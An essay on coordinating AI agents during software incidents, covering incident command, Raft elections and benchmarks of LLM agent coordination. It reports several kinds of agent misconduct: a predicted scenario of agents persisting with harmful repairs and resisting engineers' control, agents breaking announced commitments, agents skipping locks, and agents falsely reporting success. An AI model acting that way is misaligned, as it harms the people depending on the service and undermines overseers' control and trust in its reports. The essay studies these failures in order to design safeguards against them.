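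To assign a task, the commander names one person, sets a time limit in minutes, and waits for that person to confirm. The commander may not ask whether "someone" could look into a problem, because the bystander effect makes each person less likely to act. In the shop, A as commander would tell B to restart the payment service and report back in two minutes, and tell C to read the database logs without changing anything. If B doesn't confirm, A should ask B again before turning to C.

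PagerDuty also has a procedure for senior managers who interrupt with their own orders. The commander asks whether the manager wants to take command. If the manager says yes, they become the commander and everyone on the call is told. Otherwise, they must stop interrupting or leave. The responders therefore have a single source of orders, unlike the two crews over Überlingen.

An operator can enforce this division by giving the commander agent no tools for making changes. The division requires an extra agent and an extra message before every repair. For a small fault with an obvious fix, the agent that claimed the incident can act as both commander and responder.

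At the end of a shift at Google, the outgoing incident commander asks the next one to confirm the handover and stays on the call until they do. If the call drops before the outgoing commander hears the confirmation, there may be two commanders for a while, but there will always be at least one.

### Whether a leader helps

Evidence for the Incident Command System as a whole is thin. FIRESCOPE's history records tests and adoptions but no comparison with fires fought without the system. Google reports that its version shortened the average time to recovery, but gives no figures. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that as the United States extended the system from wildfires to every kind of responder, revisions simplified it in several key areas and let critical management functions atrophy. Wildland fire crews also use the system routinely, while other organisations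 may need it once in several years. Google warns that the skill fades quickly without constant use, and recommends practising by running ordinary system changes the same way.

Medical researchers have tested leadership more directly, because they can give many teams the same emergency. Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2010), in *Human factors in resuscitation*, review experiments with a life-sized mannequin whose heart appears to stop. In the main trial, 237 medical students in teams of three treated the mannequin once and then received ten minutes of extra instruction, chosen at random. One group learned the correct position for arms and shoulders. The other learned to decide what to do, tell colleagues what they should do, speak briefly and clearly, and make sure that the team followed the standard procedure. Four months later the teams treated the mannequin again:

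| Result after four months | Leadership instruction | Technical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted resuscitation in the first three minutes | 120 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Time before resuscitation began | 44 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Leadership statements, such as giving someone a task | 7 | 5 |
| Correct arm and shoulder position | 23% | 59% |

Ten minutes of instruction gained 33 seconds out of a possible 180, but made technique worse. The trial compared two kinds of instruction, so it didn't test whether appointing a leader helps. *Effects of designated leadership and team-size on cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Hunziker, O'Connell and colleagues, 2018) tested that with 408 students in 90 teams. Teams with an appointed leader gave 103 seconds of uninterrupted resuscitation, and teams without one gave 106. The margin of error allows for a benefit of at most 10 seconds from appointing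 a leader. Teams without an appointed leader also gave the first electric shock sooner, although their technique was worse. Teams of six did no better than teams of three.

So naming a leader seems to help human teams little, while knowing how to lead helps them a lot. In a team of students, somebody usually starts giving instructions without being appointed. That may not happen among identical agents, because whatever makes one start giving orders makes the others start too. Appointing a leader therefore probably matters more for agents than it did for the students, but Yuan and colleagues' tests showed that agents also need a rule for what the title means.

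Another study in the 2010 review used video recordings of 20 real resuscitations. Leaders who also treated the patient tended to lead less well, and their teams tended to perform worse. This fits PagerDuty's rule that the commander makes no repairs, though those leaders may have pitched in because the team was already struggling. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a review of research on leaders in emergency medicine, describes a training study with three scenarios. In two of them, leaders' communication scores were closely correlated with how much of a treatment checklist the team completed, but a competent team may also raise its leader's score.

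The handover studies are more worrying. In all 20 groups in one experiment, the nurses gave up the lead as soon as a junior doctor arrived, but some of the doctors were slow to take it, so their patients had no leader for a while. Hunziker and colleagues also checked 201 pieces of information that newcomers received, and 18% were wrong. Numbers that change over time, such as how many shocks the patient had received, were the most likely to be wrong. A new commander agent should therefore get such facts from the record, not from its predecessor's summary.

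### Electing a commander

At PagerDuty, a trained commander asks whether anyone on the call is in command, pauses, and takes over if nobody answers. This works because everyone can hear the same call. If a network fault splits the agents into two groups, an agent in each group can ask, get no answer, and take command.

Raft, a method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, prevents this by voting. Computers mostly use it to keep several copies of a database identical, with one copy as the leader. Applied to agents, it works like this:

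1. Time consists of numbered terms. Each term has at most one commander.
2. The commander regularly sends a heartbeat to every agent. Each agent has a timer of random length, for example between 10 and 20 seconds, and restarts it at every heartbeat.
3. An agent whose timer runs out starts the next term, votes for itself, and asks the others for their votes.
4. Each agent has one vote per term. It votes for the first candidate that asks, provided that the candidate's record of past decisions is at least as up to date as its own. It saves the vote to disk before replying, so that it can't crash, restart and vote again.
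5. A candidate with votes from more than half of all the agents, including any that have crashed, becomes commander.
6. If nobody gets a majority, the timers start again and the next to run out begins another term.
7. A commander that learns of a higher term stands down.

With five agents, a majority is three votes. Two candidates would need six votes to both win the same term, and there are only five.

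The random timers solve the symmetry problem. If all five timers ran out together, each agent would receive only its own vote, term after term. When Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of five servers, elections without randomness took more than ten seconds. With 5 milliseconds of variation in the timers, the typical interruption lasted 287 milliseconds.

Suppose the shop has five agents, with A in command in term 7, and the network splits them into a group of two and a group of three:

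| Time | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | A is in command | Heartbeats from A stop arriving |
| 14:02:08 | A has heard only from B for 8 seconds, and stands down | The timers are still running |
| 14:02:13 | Nobody is in command | D's timer runs out, and D starts term 8 |
| 14:02:14 | Nobody is in command | C and E vote for D, which takes command with three votes |
| 14:02:25 | B asks for votes and gets two, its own and A's | D directs the repair |

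A and B have to stop, even though both are working and can reach the payment service, because A can't tell whether C, D and E have crashed or the connection to them has broken. If they had crashed, A could safely carry on, but if the connection is broken, they may have elected D.

A stands down after 8 seconds because the other agents' timers run for at least 10 seconds. Standing down early is a common addition to Raft. In the basic version, A would remain leader, but an order counts only once a majority of the agents have stored it, and A can reach only B. Under either rule, B could still act on an order it received just before the split. But if the term number serves as a fencing token, the payment service will reject B's late command once D has contacted the service in term 8.

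By the time the network recovers, B may have raised its term number well above D's in failed attempts to win an election. The higher number would force D to stand down during the repair. Many systems prevent this by making an agent check whether it could win before it starts a new term.

### When there is no majority

The price of this safety is that a group without a majority can't choose a commander at all. If five agents split into groups of two, two and one, or if three of them crash, the remaining agents must leave the fault alone even if any of them could fix it. Suppose each agent is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others:

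| Agents | Votes needed | Crashes it can survive | Chance that enough agents are working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 90.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 98.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 99.9% |

An odd number of agents is best, since two are worse than one and four are worse than three. The figures are too optimistic if all the agents depend on the same model provider, because an outage there stops all of them. It is better to let small ordinary programs on separate machines do the voting and to start a language model only for the agent that wins. Ordinary programs also suit Raft, which assumes that members can crash but never break its rules, for example by voting twice.

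An agent that can't reach a majority should still alert an engineer, since a duplicate alert does little harm. But it has to wait for a vote before moving the payment traffic, unless the operator has decided that a long outage would be worse than two conflicting repairs.

### An overloaded or mistaken commander

An election guarantees that there is one commander, not that it is a good one. Suppose each responder reports to the commander once a minute on average, and the commander needs about 10 seconds to deal with a report. If *n* responders report at random moments and the handling times vary, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time in seconds until the commander has dealt with a report:

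$$\frac{10}{1-n/6}$$

That is 20 seconds with three responders and a minute with five. With six, the commander can't keep up, and the backlog grows for as long as the incident lasts. The commander would get fewer reports if responders wrote routine progress in the record and made contact only for decisions. Supervisors in between would also reduce the number of reports, but every extra layer is another place where information can go wrong.

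A mistaken commander can lead everyone in the wrong direction at once. Hunziker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 teams of three doctors treated a simulated patient with a severe allergic reaction. The patient's complaints suggested a collapsed lung, although both sides of the chest sounded the same. Only 6 of the 20 teams found the right diagnosis without help, compared with 17 of 20 when the misleading complaints were absent. In half the teams, at least one doctor reported hearing a difference between the two sides that wasn't there. No colleague corrected this, even when several had listened to the same chest.

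PagerDuty tells commanders to ask for "strong objections" before going ahead, which lets people with doubts speak up without starting a debate. It also tells them that a wrong decision is better than none. That is reasonable if the team can reverse the decision, but not if the decision could bring down all the shop's payments. Agents running the same model as the commander may raise few objections, so the operator could have a different model, or a person, review any step that is hard to undo.

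### Where people belong

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that AI agents should respond first to software faults. They would investigate, fix what they can, and call a person only for something genuinely new. Hochstein (2026) quotes this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and expects that it will often work, but he worries about incidents that are too complex for the agents. Tane assumes that the agents will recognise these and call somebody. Hochstein fears that they will instead keep attempting repairs and make things worse, so that an engineer arrives late and has to deal with the failed repairs as well as the original fault. He can also imagine engineers having to fight the agents for control.

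His argument rests on a general point about automation, that a system controlling many different situations has to be complex, and the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to work out what it is doing when it fails. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. He thinks better models may not help, because their behaviour could become harder to predict as they grow more capable. His evidence is a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways no colleague would have considered reasonable. The runaway repair is a prediction, and he gives no example of one.

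The two mainly disagree about whether an agent can tell when it can't handle an incident. An operator can make this ability matter less by taking the decision to call for help away from the agent. For example, an ordinary program could call an engineer after the first failed repair, or whenever payments get worse after a change, regardless of how the agent judges its progress.

Some teams let agents respond first but leave most repairs to people. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts an agent to investigate it. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because answers from a model were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds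 later. The engineer on call read it, decided what to do, and typed one sentence. For difficult judgements, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. If ten agents notice the same incident, they file only one ticket with another team, because they record it with a form of compare-and-set.

The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls. That figure reflects its read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, which gives it little chance to do damage, and doesn't show how well it would repair things. The team also sells the product the agent runs on, and the write-up omits the number of wrong diagnoses.

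Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for faults in the systems that test and release the company's code. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most often, it then proposes a fix as a code change, which the engineer on call reviews and releases. A separate agent can turn new features up or down by itself. Anthropic sells this product too, and doesn't compare it with engineers working alone.

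Leaving the decision to a person takes time. If a service is allowed only 13 minutes of downtime in three months, an outage would typically use up all of it before either team's engineer had an analysis to read. For such a service, the operator could let agents carry out a few tested, reversible repairs immediately and require an engineer's approval for everything else.

An engineer who steps in also has to be able to stop the agents. The election rules allow this if the operator lets a person start a new term without a vote. For example, if the engineer takes command in term 9, the payment service then refuses every change from agents still working under term 8. Those agents can still read logs and answer questions. This would prevent them from making changes that conflict with the engineer's, but the engineer would still have to find out what they had already changed. That is easier to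 learn from a log of their commands than from their own account of the incident.

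## How well language model agents follow coordination protocols

Ordinary programs are better suited than language models to a method such as Raft, whose members must never break its rules. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, that agents exchange free text instead of messages in a fixed format, and that meanings can drift as agents pass messages on. An operator could still write an election or a tie-breaking rule into the agents' instructions and trust them to follow it, which is less work than building software to enforce it. Researchers have tested agents on several tasks of this kind, mostly with models from 2025.

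### Electing a leader by conversation

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model could elect a leader. Each agent had a unique name and could message only its neighbours. The agents all wrote their messages at the same time, in rounds, with enough rounds for information to cross the network and come back. Each agent then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it was the leader. The election succeeded only if exactly one agent answered "Yes".

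The same models also had to form pairs, and to sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same one. The table shows how often the whole network got it right:

| Model | Exactly one leader | Correct pairs | Correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 55% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 55% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 33% | 22% |
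| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 12% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 36% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 30% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 18% | 14% |

These models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the best of them could already elect a leader almost every time. A short program can elect one every time, as long as messages arrive. In that program, each agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard, and by the last round every agent knows whether that name is its own.

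The program would also work with 100 agents. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and the success rate on every task fell steadily to near zero as the networks grew. That model was already unreliable in small networks, so a newer one might work in larger networks.

In a Gemini 2.5 Pro transcript of the pairing task, two neighbours told each other that they were about to pair up with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither neighbour wrote again, and each ended up alone because it believed the other was taken. In the grouping task, several Gemini 2.5 Pro agents noticed that too many of them had chosen group 2, and they all moved to group 3 at once. Agents also tended to believe each other. In a run with o4-mini, one agent wrongly announced in the last round that all connections ran through it, and two of the other three changed their answers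 to match.

Agents need to know when they have heard enough to decide. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for a calculation, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents and required every agent to submit the correct overall answer. Of the three open models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 37% success, GPT-OSS-120B 17% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8%. DeepSeek's success fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100, but the amount of data also grew with the number of agents, which made the task harder even for a single agent holding all of it.

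Liu and colleagues sorted about 300 runs by what went wrong. In 37% of them, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others, in one case from only 28 out of 100. In 30%, the agents submitted different answers. Agents received no more messages after answering, so they couldn't correct themselves. An agent in the shop would also be answering too early if it read one colleague's report that payments looked normal, closed the incident and stopped reading messages.

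In some runs a leader emerged without anyone appointing it. The study defines a leader as an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, runs with such a leader never succeeded, while a third of the runs without one did. Liu and colleagues think the leader was overwhelmed by data, like a commander with too many reports to handle. But these leaders only received more messages than the other agents and had no authority to delegate. The researchers also didn't assign leaders at random, so whatever made a run difficult may have caused both the concentration of messages and the failure.

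### Getting out of step

In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether agents can break symmetry. They placed agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11, and each agent repeatedly chose one of two colours, trying to differ from its two neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a clash, they clash again, possibly forever. Because each ring has an odd number of agents, at least one clash always remains. The score is 100% if the ring has only one clash throughout the run, and 0% if it never improves on its starting state.

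| Who chooses | 3 agents | 5 agents | 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Program that updates its colour 30% of the time | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Program that picks a colour at random | 69% | 54% | 50% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, worked out that it should sometimes wait a turn to see whether its neighbours would resolve the clash. Once its rings had settled, they almost never got worse again, which the random programs couldn't match. But the program that updates 30% of the time still scored higher, partly because it didn't have to discover how to coordinate first. In the shop, customers couldn't pay while the agents were working that out.

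Weaker models can sometimes use a strategy that they can't find on their own. The smaller o3-mini failed on the ring of three without help, but broke the loop in two of three runs when its instructions included o3's notes. In a small preliminary test, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest number should switch and the rest should stay, a rule that an operator could have given the agents at the start.

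People seem to find it easier than language models do to keep the same choice while a group is trying to coordinate. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares the two in a game where each member of a group of 2 to 17 secretly chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round everyone got the same feedback, such as "too high by 25", and could choose again, for up to 15 rounds. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the human results came from an experiment published in 2011.

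Suppose three players' total is 30 too high. If each player subtracts 30, the total ends up 60 too low. This is a pile-up, because each agent makes the whole correction. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in each round, while groups of models corrected about 139%, so the models kept overshooting.

Some people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. These people made up 4% of players in small groups, 12% in medium ones and 19% in large ones. No model did this, and most models changed their number in nearly every round. With exact feedback, small human groups needed 4.3 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for the models. But when players were told only "too high" or "too low", the DeepSeek models beat people in small and medium groups if they reasoned before answering.

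Maini and colleagues also told models to develop consistent roles, which didn't reliably help. The instruction didn't say which agent should take which role, so identical copies had no way to divide the roles. Training had more effect. Rewarding a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number raised the chance that it did so from almost 0 to almost 100%. Groups whose agents kept their numbers some of the time often solved the most games, because a group that never changes its numbers can't correct an error.

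### Waiting for each other

Agents that claim each system before changing it can deadlock. For example, a repair may need both the payment service and the backup, and B claims one while C claims the other. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides of it to eat. If every agent picks up its left fork and waits for the right one, nobody can eat.

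At each step an agent could take a fork, put its forks down or wait. A run counted as a deadlock if all the forks were in use but nobody could eat, or if some agents still hadn't eaten enough after 30 steps. The agents exchanged no messages, and each model had 20 or 30 runs under each condition:

| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
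| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, none of the models did better than random moves, though there were too few runs to tell whether GPT-5.2 matched them. Taking turns solved the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 waited too much, so many of its runs reached the time limit.

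The researchers then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Change | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds | 0% |
| Five rounds | 5% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered ones left | 0% |
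| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

One round of messages hardly helped, because the agents all announced their plans at once and could not then revise them. Three rounds worked, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. The rule for odd and even numbers took one paragraph of instructions, and agents that followed it also ate more often than agents that negotiated. The shop's agents could do the equivalent by claiming systems in a fixed order, such as the payment service always before the backup. B and C would then both try to claim the service first, and whichever failed would hold nothing the other needed.

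After three rounds of messages, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. If each agent did so independently, all five would follow their announcements in about 26% of steps. They still avoided deadlock, because a deadlock requires all five agents to be stuck at once and one agent acting unexpectedly can break it. In the shop, however, if A and C say they will stay out while B restarts the service, one of them intervening anyway is enough to take down all payments.

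### Breaking a promise to volunteer

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measured how often models go back on an announcement when they have a reason to. In its volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, and a player who abstains gets $1 if someone else volunteers but loses $5 if nobody does. The experimenters assigned the model an announcement, told it how many other players had announced they would volunteer, and asked what it would actually do. The nine models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025.

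On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 35% of situations with three players, 41% with five and 37% with ten. The rate varied much more between models than between group sizes. GPT-5-mini went against its announcement half the time at every group size, while Qwen3-235B never did with three or four players and did at most 25% of the time in larger groups.

One would expect a player that wants the most money and trusts everyone else's announcement to break its own in exactly half of the possible situations. With *n* players there are 2*n* situations, since the player has announced one of two choices and between 0 and *n* − 1 of the others have announced that they will volunteer. The player gains by withdrawing if it and at least one other player announced that they would volunteer, which covers *n* − 1 situations. It also gains by volunteering after all if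 nobody announced that they would, which brings the total to *n*.

In groups of three to five, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke their announcements only in these situations. The study classifies such deviations as harmless to the group because it assumes that the other players keep their word. That assumption could fail in a group of three copies of either model. If all three announced that they would volunteer, each would see two other volunteers and withdraw, leaving the group with no volunteer.

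These results are weak evidence about how agents that share a goal would behave. Each model was instructed to maximise its own payout, and volunteering always cost it something, whereas the shop's agents lose nothing by restarting the service. The models also hadn't chosen the announcements they went against. A fairer test for the shop would let agents make their own announcements and score the agents on whether payments recover.

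### Testing a response arrangement

An operator can find out how its own agents behave by causing faults on purpose in a test copy of the shop with simulated customers. Suppose the arrangement is the backup ladder, with B first, C after 40 seconds and A after 80, combined with 30-second leases in a shared record and fencing tokens. The operator might run these four tests:

| Test | How to stage it | What should happen |
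|---|---|---|
| Plain fault | Make the payment service reject payments | B repairs it, and A and C stay out |
| Silent owner | Stop B before the fault, or freeze it just after it claims the incident | C takes over, and the software rejects any late command from B |
| Slow messages | Hold back B's announcement for 60 seconds | C tries to claim the incident and fails, because B already holds it |
| Duplicate alert | Report the same fault as "payment errors" and "abandoned checkouts" | The system opens one incident, and one agent responds |

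The operator should vary each test. B could freeze before its claim, between its last check and its command, or halfway through the restart. B could also keep sending heartbeats after losing its permission to restart anything. Some runs should combine two problems, since the DynamoDB outage required both a slow program and an early clean-up.

Each run yields four measurements:

- The *gap rate* is the share of runs in which no agent starts a repair before a deadline. On this ladder, C starts within 50 seconds of a fault if B is down, so a deadline of 60 seconds would be reasonable for a run in which B is already down.
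- The *duplicate rate* is the share of runs in which more than one agent's repair takes effect. The operator should also count the commands that the software blocked. If agents tried to make a second repair in 30 of 300 runs and the software stopped all 30, the duplicate rate is zero, but only because of the software.
- The *time to first action* runs from the fault to the first command that changes something. The slowest runs matter more than the average. A run in which nobody acts must count as slower than all the others, because leaving it out would make an arrangement with many gaps look fast.
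- The *interference damage* is the number of payments lost beyond what the same fault costs when a single agent repairs it alone. If a lone repair loses 200 payments and a run with three agents loses 900, interference cost 700.

The measurements should come from the payment systems' logs rather than the agents' reports. In the CoAgent rollout test, both agents reported success while the bad version was still in place.

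A handful of successful runs proves very little. If an arrangement fails with probability *p*, the chance that *N* independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the operator needs enough runs that an arrangement with a 1% failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^N \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

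Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. A limit of 10% takes 29 such runs, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If one run fails, the operator needs 473 runs in total to support the 1% limit, and should also find out why that run failed. By this standard, the 0% results in the deadlock experiment are weak evidence, because each comes from only 20 or 30 runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's margin of error extends to 16% with 20 runs and 11% with 30.

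Each of the four tests needs its own 299 runs, because success with plain faults doesn't show what happens when B is silent. That makes about 1,200 runs, which ten test copies of the shop could finish in 20 hours if each run takes ten minutes. Being 95% confident in the gap rate and the duplicate rate for all four tests at once would take about 505 runs of each test. If the real shop has 20 payment faults a year, a 1% failure rate means about one failed response every five years.

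The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real incidents. Repeating one fault 299 times with the same wording and timing mostly shows that the agents can handle that fault. The operator should also repeat the tests after changing the model or its instructions, since results can differ greatly between models.

### What to enforce and what to leave to the agents

Enforcement is most justified where one mistake can take the shop down. Telling agents to follow a rule makes violations less likely, but a payment service that accepts commands only from the current holder makes them harmless. Cursor's agents sometimes changed a shared file without taking the lock, which was possible only because the lock wasn't enforced.

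Agents' own judgement can still be better than a fixed rule at choosing who does a job. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested how well agents using seven different models settled conflicts without negotiating. Nearly all the conflicts were over goals. With five of the models, agents agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts, and with Gemma 4 12B they agreed on 99%. A random draw decided the conflicts that agents couldn't settle. With every model, teams finished an average of 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner than under a rule that favoured the lowest number, on jobs that take about 13 steps at best, though some teams did worse than under the rule.

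Agreement may also depend on which models are involved. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Hayler and colleagues found that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. An operator that replaces one of three copies with a different model to guard against shared errors of judgement may therefore make the agents worse at coordinating without explicit rules. Claims enforced by software work the same way whichever model makes them.

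The shop can split the work between the agents and ordinary software. The agents decide whether two alerts have the same cause, which agent is best placed to respond and which repair to try. The software numbers the agents, runs the timers, grants the claim to one agent and blocks commands from the rest, so the payment service gets only one repair even if the agents disagree about who should respond.

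In *TraceFix* (2026), a language model writes a coordination protocol from a plain description of a task. A program called a model checker then searches the protocol's possible orders of events for deadlocks and for cases where two agents use the same resource at once. This check can find a rare sequence of events that 299 test runs would probably miss, but it covers only the protocol as written, so the operator still has to test whether the agents follow it.

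Enforcing a protocol in software can also cause failures, because the software applies even a bad rule strictly. Suppose agent B holds the claim and keeps renewing it, but has misread the logs and is repairing the wrong service. Agent C knows the right repair, but the software stops C from making it. A limit on how long an agent can hold a claim without making progress would eventually let C take over, and an engineer with the power to reassign the claim could hand it to C sooner.
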